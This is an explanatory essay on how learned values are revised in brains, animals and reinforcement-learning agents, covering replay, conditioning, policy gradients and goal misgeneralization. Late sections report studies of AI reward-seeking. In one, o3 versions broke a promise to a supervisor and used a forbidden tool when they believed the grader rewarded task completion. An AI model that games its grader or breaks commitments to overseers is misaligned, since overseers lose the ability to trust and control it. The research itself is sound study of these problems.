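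Surprise seemed to influence what people replayed, much as it does in prioritized sweeping. Players whose brains responded more strongly to prediction errors, whether positive or negative, later showed more replay of the starting point and more switching. Responses in the anterior cingulate cortex and basal ganglia, among other areas, predicted both replay and switching. Replay was also strongest in the first rest, soon after the reward amounts had changed, and declined as the players got used to them.

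All of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that replay caused the switching. When Momennejad and colleagues split the games by whether the amounts varied randomly, the link between replay and switching was significant only in the games with random variation. They suggest that the other games may have been easy enough to solve without replay.

In their published comments, the reviewers of Momennejad and colleagues' paper also worried about the small sample and the many ways to analyse such data. They proposed another explanation for the replay, in which people revisit random points during a rest and keep going wherever they find a disagreement between stored values.

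They also suggested how to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the left register in a room pays \$1 and the right one \$8, and the experimenter swaps the amounts. Both registers now pay a surprising amount, but the best amount in the room is still \$8, so the value of going to the room hasn't changed. Players should replay the starting point a lot if surprise at the registers triggers replay, but very little if the trigger is a disagreement they discover at the starting point.

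They also comment on people who don't switch. The picture of the starting point never appears while the amounts are changing, so a player who sees it again might think the old amounts are back. This player would have noticed the change and could have worked out what it meant for the first choice, but would still have a reason to stick with that choice.

### Which memories to replay first

A brain has far more memories than it can replay in 30 seconds. Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, proposed that it should start with the ones that will most improve future decisions. Their ranking multiplies two quantities, gain and need:

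$$\text{priority}(s,a) = \text{gain}(s,a) \times \text{need}(s).$$

The gain is how much more reward the agent would get from state $s$ if the update changed its choice there:

$$\text{gain}(s,a) = \sum_{a'} \left[\pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid s)\right] \hat Q_{\text{new}}(s,a').$$

The need is how often the agent expects to visit $s$ in future, which it can read from its successor representation.

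If a coin worth 0.5 lies beside the key in the corridor, lowering the key's value from 1 to 0 makes the agent switch from an option worth 0 to one worth 0.5, so the gain from the update is 0.5. An update for a second corridor might have the same gain, but if the agent goes there only one day in twenty, the need is about twenty times as high for the first corridor. The agent should therefore replay the update for the first corridor before the other.

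In this example, the agent has only one available action in each state between the key and the chest, so updating any of those states changes no choice and has a gain of 0. But one-step updates can correct the key's value only by going through those states. An agent that ranked single updates strictly by this formula would therefore never start. It has to consider whole sequences of updates or give every update a small minimum gain.

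#### Backward replay and untravelled routes

Prioritized sweeping corrected the key's value in only ten updates by working backwards from the chest. Human replay can also run backwards. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields fast enough to show the order of replayed items. People at rest replayed sequences of objects much faster than they had seen them, and the replay reversed direction after a reward.

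Replay may also help update the value of routes that a person hasn't just taken. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) describes an MEG study in which people learned six sequences, each with one of three starting items and one of two end items. Two sequences with the same start then taught them that only one of the end items brought a reward. After a rest, they also preferred the sequences with that end item among the other four, though none of these had recently brought them a reward. The study's researchers suggested that replay had spread the new value to the other starting items.

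The same paper offers an explanation that doesn't involve passing values back. In its memory model, a reward makes the brain store an item more strongly, and remembering one item brings back others that share its context. The model developed a similar preference after a simulated rest, but not before it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann, Cheng and Piray, 2023) also ranks memories without calculating gain. It ranks them by how strongly the animal stored each experience, how similar the experience is to the last one replayed, and whether the animal has replayed it recently.

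In *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020) recorded from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, while rats learned a new route to a reward. The hippocampus replayed places connected with reward, and even a better path that the rats had never used. The study also provides evidence that the rats could not settle into a stable route without the hippocampal activity that accompanied learning.

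Momennejad and colleagues point to theoretical work and rat experiments suggesting that better-than-expected rewards prompt more replay than worse-than-expected ones. If so, the key's value might recover faster after someone refills the chest than it falls after someone empties it. They couldn't test this in their own study because most of the surprises in it were positive.

### Changed rewards and changed routes

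A person who uses a successor representation should adapt better to a changed reward than to a changed route. In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues found that people did revise their first choice more often when the rewards at the end had changed than when the later states led to different ends. The participants still adapted to some of the changed routes, which someone using only a successor representation couldn't do without following those routes again.

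A simpler possible explanation is that people keep an ordinary model of the task but learn changes in routes more slowly than changes in rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a multi-stage task, included such a learner among its simulations. The learner corrected rewards with a step size of 0.9 and routes with a step size of 0.3, so one new experience produced 90% of the correction for a reward but only 30% for a route. After three experiences, the figures were 99.9% and 66%. A difference between the two after brief retraining therefore isn't enough to show that people store expected visits.

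These tasks have only a few steps, so they do not show how people handle choices far from the reward. A person who adapts in one of them might still fail to revise a choice ten steps away.

### A cue that predicts another cue

Animal researchers can separate the parts of a sequence by teaching them in different phases. In second-order conditioning, the animal first learns that one cue, such as a light, predicts food. Then a second cue, such as a tone, comes before the light, without any food. The animal begins to respond to the tone as well. The light corresponds to the state in front of the chest, and the tone to the state one step earlier.

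In 1972, Rizley and Rescorla tested whether the response to the second cue depends on the first. They presented the first cue alone until the animals stopped responding to it, a procedure called extinction. According to the University of Alberta's *Study 5*, a course page on these experiments, the response to the second cue was completely unaffected.

Holland and Rescorla got a similar result in 1975 by devaluing the food. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* reports that devaluation reduced the animals' response to the first cue, which had predicted food, but not to the second, which had predicted the first cue. *On the origin of the reward function*, a review from December 2025, gives the same account and notes that this combination is odd.

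One-step learning predicts this pattern if the response depends on stored value. During training, the tone gains value because the light already has some. When the food or the light later loses value, the tone is absent, so no prediction error corrects the tone's value. In the corridor, the correction eventually spread back over daily walks, but these animals got no further pairings of the tone and the light.

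#### Pigeons gave the opposite result

Rashotte, Griffin and Sisk (1977), in *Second-order conditioning of the pigeon's keypeck*, trained pigeons with lights on a small disc. A white light came before grain, 30 times a day for 20 days, and the pigeons learned to peck it. Then a blue light came before the white one, and no grain followed. The birds first pecked the blue light after about ten pairings on average, roughly as quickly as they had learned to peck the white one. In control groups, where the lights came in no fixed order or the white light had never predicted grain, the birds didn't learn to peck the blue light.

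When Rashotte and colleagues extinguished pecking at the white light, pecking at the blue light dropped markedly too. The birds had apparently connected the blue light with the white light and not just with pecking.

*Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* lists several other studies on each side of this disagreement. Timing may be one reason for it. According to *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning*, a 2021 review, the second cue tends to become connected with the response when cues come one after the other, while cues that appear together tend to become connected with each other. The review adds that long experience with the first cue also weakens the connection between cues.

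The pigeon results don't fit this explanation well. In the basic procedure, the blue light came before the white light, not with it, and the birds had already seen the white light 600 times with grain. Both facts should have made the blue light independent of the white one. Some other difference must matter, perhaps the species or the kind of response.

#### The order of learning

Sensory preconditioning, a related procedure, gives a clearer result. The animal first learns that the tone comes before the light, and then that the light predicts food. The light has no value during the first stage, so the prediction error at the tone is $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$ and the tone gains no stored value. If the animal later responds to the tone, it has to work out the connection between the tone and food from what it knows about both cues.

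Devaluation should then affect the tone immediately, and it does. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* — 

a 2020 paper on 13 rats — some of the animals got the food together with a drug that made them ill, and the others got the two separately. The rats that associated the food with illness responded less to the preconditioned cue in the first two trials of the test. The difference soon disappeared because both groups stopped responding when no food came.

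*Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017) tested whether rats would press a lever just to make a cue appear. They pressed it for a second-order cue but not for a preconditioned one. The training differed only in whether the rats learned the link between two cues before or after learning about the reward.

Together, these experiments suggest that only the cue with no stored value adjusts correctly when the food changes. A second-order cue has its own value, which can remain after the reason for it is gone. The rats also learned to press a lever to get a second-order cue, which shows that such a cue does more than trigger a reflex.

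### Working for a cue after devaluation

Psychologists call a cue's power to strengthen a new response conditioned reinforcement. Even a cue that came directly before the reward can keep this power after the reward loses its value. In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) found that animals still learned a new response to obtain a cue whose reward had been devalued.

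This seems to conflict with Holland and Rescorla's finding that devaluation weakens the response to a first cue. But Holland and Rescorla measured how the animals behaved when the cue appeared, which may depend on whether they expect food they still want, whereas Parkinson and colleagues measured whether the animals would work to make the cue appear. An animal could stop preparing for food when it sees a light and still press a lever to switch the light on.

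### Extinguishing the last response in a chain

Experiments with chains of responses come closest to the corridor, which is a chain of actions. In 2001, Olmstead and colleagues trained rats to press one lever to gain access to a second lever, which delivered cocaine. Some of the rats then had sessions with only the second lever, which no longer delivered anything. When the first lever was available again, these rats pressed it less than rats that hadn't had those sessions.

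In 2016, Thrailkill and Bouton found a similar effect with food. Their rats learned to make one response that led to a signal for a second response, which produced food. Extinguishing the second response on its own weakened the first. So the rats carried the change back one step without going through the whole chain again, unlike the rats that kept responding to a second-order cue.

Thrailkill and Bouton also checked whether the rats had simply become discouraged. They trained rats on two chains and extinguished the last response of only one. This weakened that chain's first response more than the other's, so the correction reached the action that depended on the lost reward.

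## Whether internalized instrumental values receive any signal for revision

In the chain experiments, rats made the first response less often once the second stopped producing anything, so they still treated the first as a means. An agent can also come to value a means for its own sake. Suppose it first picked up the key to open the chest, and now wants the key whether or not the chest is worth opening. The key then has an internalized instrumental value. On one view, nothing that happens at the chest can correct such a value.

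### The argument for independence

*The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), by the psychologist Gordon Allport, is the classic statement of this view. It argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. One example is a sailor who came to love the sea while earning a living on it. Years later, the ex-sailor is a wealthy banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages but still longs for the sea.

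Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, think the same could happen in machines. *What goals will AIs have?* suggests that training could turn generally useful means into goals in themselves. For example, an AI system might develop a curiosity drive because learning new things helps with many tasks. The paper's three human forecasters gave chances of 50%, 80% and 50% that such goals, or other stand-ins for reward, would feature prominently in an advanced system.

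The key's stored value predicts reward from the chest, so finding the chest empty contradicts it. The argument for independence is that no observation can contradict a value the agent places on the key for its own sake, because such a value predicts nothing.

Whether an agent's internalized instrumental value receives any signal for revision depends on how the agent stores it. The value may be a learned estimate, a reward that the agent gives itself, a habit of choosing the key, or a pattern in a network that has stopped learning.

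### A learned estimate

A stored value can look independent of the reward it came from for a long time. With one walk a day and a step size of 0.1, the key's value is still 0.995 after 40 visits to an empty chest. Someone who watched only those 40 days would see the agent fetch a useless key every day, and might conclude that it valued keys for their own sake.

Most of the correction still happens by the 150th walk, as long as the agent keeps visiting the key and keeps learning, so a slow response is weak evidence that a value has become independent.

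### An agent that rewards itself

Suppose instead that the agent gives itself a reward of 0.5 whenever it picks up the key, in addition to any reward from the task. While the chest gives a reward of 1, the key's value to this agent is 1.5. When the chest stops giving a reward, the key's value falls to 0.5 and stays there.

If fetching the key costs 0.2, the agent still comes out 0.3 ahead by its own count, although every trip loses 0.2 of task reward. Once its estimates have settled, the stored value of fetching the key is 0.3, and the prediction error is

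$$0.5 - 0.2 + 0 - 0.3 = 0.$$

The argument for independence holds for this agent. The key has lost the value it got from the chest, as it should, and its remaining value of 0.5 never depended on the chest.

Better learning methods don't help, because the self-reward enters the calculation like any other reward. A perfect detector would detect the empty chest, a global restart would clear every estimate, and prioritized sweeping would recompute them all in ten updates, but the result would still be 0.3 with each method.

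The harm depends on the agent's alternatives to the key. If a coin worth 0.5 lies beside the key, the agent switches to it after 124 walks. If the coin is worth only 0.2, the agent never switches and loses 0.4 of task reward every day, 0.2 by leaving the coin and 0.2 by taking the key.

Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps because they speed up learning. A method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 avoids the problem by subtracting the bonus later. In the corridor, the agent would receive 0.5 for picking up the key and lose 0.5 at the end of the episode. The bonus would then add nothing to the total, so the key's value would fall to 0 along with the chest's.

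### A habit in the policy

Some agents store no values at all. They adjust their policy directly, making actions more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* uses the standard rule for this, the policy gradient, which Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) write as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

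Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J$ for the expected total reward, and $G$ for the reward collected from that step to the end of the episode.

Take an agent that chooses between the key and the coin with a single adjustable number $\theta$, so that it picks the key with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ when it picks the key and $-p$ when it picks the coin. Weighting each by how often it happens gives an average update proportional to

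$$p(1-p)\,(G_{\text{key}} - G_{\text{coin}}).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. The same shortfall in reward at the chest therefore has about 250 times less effect on an agent that almost always takes the key than on one that takes it half the time. The table shows how long the agent needs to unlearn the habit if the chest gives a reward of 0, the coin gives 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. The figures assume every update equals the average one.

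| Probability of taking the key when the chest goes empty | $p(1-p)$ | Episodes until it falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | about 270 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 2,200 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | about 20,000 |

The agent learns so slowly because it rarely tries the alternative. Under the simplest form of the rule, an episode with a total reward of 0 changes nothing, so the agent learns only on the one day in a thousand when it takes the coin. Many methods first subtract a running average from the reward. An empty chest then produces an update proportional to $1-p$, but the average update over all days stays the same.

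The signal is tiny but not zero. If the agent learned the habit by the same rule, when the chest gave a reward of 1 and the coin 0.5, going from 0.5 to 0.999 also took about 20,000 episodes, so unlearning the habit is no slower than learning it was.

Distance does not matter here because the rule uses the reward for the rest of the episode. A detector can also help if its alarm resets the policy. At $p = 0.5$, the agent tries the coin every other day, and the probability of taking the key falls to 0.1 within about 270 episodes.

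### Weights that no longer change

Developers often stop training a neural network before they put it to use. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, then stay fixed, so no reward, error or alarm can change them, however often the network visits the chest.

A network's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Zheng and colleagues also tested RL², which trains a network with a memory to adapt within its lifetime. Such a network can respond to changed rewards because its memory changes. Similarly, a language model that reads "the chest is empty" in its instructions may leave the key behind, but only if training has already taught it to respond that way. If it fetches keys regardless of what it knows about chests, reading that the chest is empty won't stop it.

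### How outcome-based training credits an episode

Language models learn some of their skills through outcome-based training. The model attempts a whole task, such as fixing a program, and a grader scores the result. The grader is often an automatic test. In the simplest version, the training algorithm then makes every choice in the attempt more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad. With one score $R$ at the end and no discounting, the policy gradient becomes

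$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Every step gets the same credit. In the corridor, picking up the key would get as much credit as opening the chest, so the correction wouldn't have to pass back from one estimate to the next.

This kind of training has a different weakness, which is that it can't tell which steps mattered within a single attempt. It has to compare attempts. Suppose a model has learned to make a backup copy before every programming task because the tests once required one, and the tests no longer do. It makes eight attempts, of which four pass. The algorithm subtracts the average score of 0.5, so each attempt counts as $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. If all eight include the backup, the credits for that step add up to

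$$4 \times 0.5 - 4 \times 0.5 = 0.$$

If six attempts include the backup and three of those pass, the sum is again 0. The habit can survive indefinitely because it doesn't affect the score. If only two of the six pass, while both attempts without a backup do, the sum is $2 \times 0.5 - 4 \times 0.5 = -1$, and the backup becomes less likely. Training can therefore change an early step easily, but only if that step affects the score and the model sometimes leaves it out.

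*What goals will AIs have?* gives an argument that training should remove independent goals in the long run. If a model pursues anything other than a high score, it will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will push it towards the score. The article also lists several objections, including that training has a finite number of steps and that situations where the two goals conflict may be too rare to matter.

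You also can't tell from the score why a model behaved well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare a model that does what its developers intend with one that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two can behave identically while being graded, so they get the same score and training doesn't favor either one.

### Reward functions that mix means with ends

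A designer can build the self-reward into an agent by accident. Developers often let an AI system learn its reward function from people's choices, and people choose many things as means to something else. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may only want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a learned reward function confuses means with ends.

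Their example is a task that never ends and has three states:

- The common state gives a reward of 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step.
- The instrumental goal gives $-1$. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state.

The best policy is to keep moving. It earns an average reward per step of

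$$r^* = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.19. The average is low because the agent spends about 100 steps in the common state each round.

Suppose the learned reward function is right about the other two states but gives the instrumental goal $+1$ instead of $-1$. Under this function, moving on earns an average of 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1. The agent therefore stays and receives a true reward of $-1$ at every step, the worst average possible in this task.

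Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion $\beta$ as the share of value that has been mixed into the reward. Up to scale and a constant, the learned function is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a very high value, since the terminal goal is one step away. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a $\beta$ of just over 6% is enough to make the agent stay there. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, about 0.2% is enough. They prove the general result for this task: for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the agent ends up with $-1$ if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

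Two conditions make the task so sensitive. The agent can't visit the high-reward state often, and it can visit a state with high value and low reward as often as it likes. The corridor meets the first condition because the agent can open the chest only once per episode. It would meet the second if the agent could put the key down and collect its self-reward repeatedly.

They also show how the confusion can arise. Suppose people judge a short piece of behaviour by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. A common learning method assumes they judge by the rewards alone. If the method compares single steps, the reward function it learns equals the value function plus a constant, so the confusion is complete.

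Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues describe. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem covers only the three-state task, though, and they leave a more general version to future work.

If the terminal goal's reward changed, an agent stuck at the instrumental goal would never find out. It also gets no error signal from the true reward of $-1$, because it learns only from $\hat r$. A correction would have to change $\hat r$, for example through new human choices that distinguish means from ends.

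### Keys and chests

The best-known experiment on a machine that seems to value a means for its own sake also uses keys and chests. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest used up one key and gave a reward, while keys gave none. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

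The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it also tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that one reason the agent may have learned to collect keys is that success at that goal is less sparse than success at opening chests, and the two were correlated in training.

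Another of their experiments shows that a habit can conflict with a stored value. In CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The part of the agent that estimates values rated positions next to the wall highest, whether or not the coin was there. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the part that chooses actions took the agent through it in all 114 cases, away from the positions with the highest estimated value. Correcting such an agent's value estimates might not correct its behaviour.

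*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case. An agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It had trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were usually around. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after they had become useless.

These results leave open whether the agents could have revised their goals. In the keys-and-chests test, the agent's weights were fixed, so it couldn't learn from the new mazes. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin.

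Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training provides such experience. A level can provide a signal against pursuing the wrong goal only if the two goals conflict there, meaning that some policy that is best for the wrong goal is not best for the right one. In their version of keys and chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the conflicting levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training produced agents that collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the levels were conflicting ones.

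They then tried training methods that look for levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible score. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in levels with few chests, so these methods should show it more of those levels. They worked very well when they could calculate the best possible score exactly. The most flexible version then learned the right goal even when only one in 100,000 of the original levels was of the conflicting kind.

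In practice, a method usually has to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent has reached. In keys and chests, this estimate was so poor that the flexible method did worse than ordinary training. An agent that always collects too many keys rarely gets a high score in a level with few chests, so there is little evidence that a better score is possible.

### Internal rewards that depend on the past

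The agent with the self-reward was stuck because that reward stayed at 0.5 whatever happened with the chest. But an internal reward can vary. Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network to produce one from the agent's whole history, including its past task rewards. They adjusted the network over many simulated lifetimes so that the agents would collect as much task reward as possible. The agents started each lifetime with a random policy and learned only from the internal reward.

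In one task, object A gave a reward of 1 and object C gave $-1$, and the two rewards swapped every 250 episodes. Agents with the learned internal reward recovered much faster after a swap than agents that learned from the task reward. A few episodes before each swap, the network producing the internal reward began to give negative rewards for the agent's usual choice, which made the policy less certain. This keeps $p$ away from 1, where the policy gradient almost vanishes. When the experimenters removed the history from the network's input, performance dropped sharply.

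An internal reward for the key could work the same way, giving the agent 0.5 only if the chest has recently given a reward. The agent would then value the key for its own sake, but the key would still lose that value after the chest became empty.

The experiments don't quite test this. Zheng and colleagues also used a task in which a key gave no reward itself but opened boxes. The internal reward encouraged agents to fetch the key, and they learned to open good boxes, while agents that learned only from the task reward never opened any. But one of the boxes always gave a reward between 0 and 0.5, so fetching the key never became pointless. In the other task, the swaps came at regular intervals, and the network had been trained on them over many earlier lifetimes. An unexpected change that makes a means useless is harder to handle, and a network that had never been trained on one would not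 have learned to respond to it.

### Changing course because of a belief

An agent may not need to open an empty chest if it can learn in another way that the chest is empty. The rats in the devaluation experiments stopped pressing a lever after learning elsewhere that the food made them ill. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested whether language models also change their behaviour when they learn something new about what brings reward.

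Researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. For the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, not how a model behaved.

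The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although they needed it to finish a programming task. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
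| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version changed its behaviour by 78 percentage points, even though no grader had rewarded or penalized either copy for keeping promises under the new beliefs. It seems to have broken the promise largely as a means to a high score, and to have mostly stopped when it came to believe that this wouldn't help. So a model can revise a means without experiencing the change in reward or waiting for prediction errors to propagate back.

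The study doesn't test whether a model can revise something that it values for its own sake. The documents changed what the model believed would please the grader, but they gave it no reason to care less about pleasing the grader. If the model first cared about this as a means and later came to value it for its own sake, the experiment didn't target that value. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish models that want the grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it for some further purpose.

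The evidence is also limited because it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers changed the models' weights to instil the beliefs, so the results don't show what a model with fixed weights would do. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke their promises less often than the same model had before it read them.

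A direct test would start with a model that keeps giving something up to pursue a means, even when it correctly predicts that the means no longer leads to reward. The experimenters would then test whether any new belief or experience made it stop.

### Values that feel basic but keep learning

Some writers on alignment doubt that people's values divide neatly into means and ends. A skilled Go player may find certain moves elegant and enjoy them for their own sake, but that sense of elegance keeps changing with experience, because beautiful moves that lose games gradually stop looking beautiful. In terms of the corridor, the player's sense of elegance is a learned estimate that winning and losing still correct, even though it feels like a basic preference.

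Other human goals seem to behave more like habits in a policy. A desire for money may strengthen an activity for years, and the person may continue it after losing interest in money. Someone who enjoys the activity may not be able to tell which kind of value it is. To find out, they would have to keep doing it after it stopped paying and see whether the enjoyment faded, which could take a long time.
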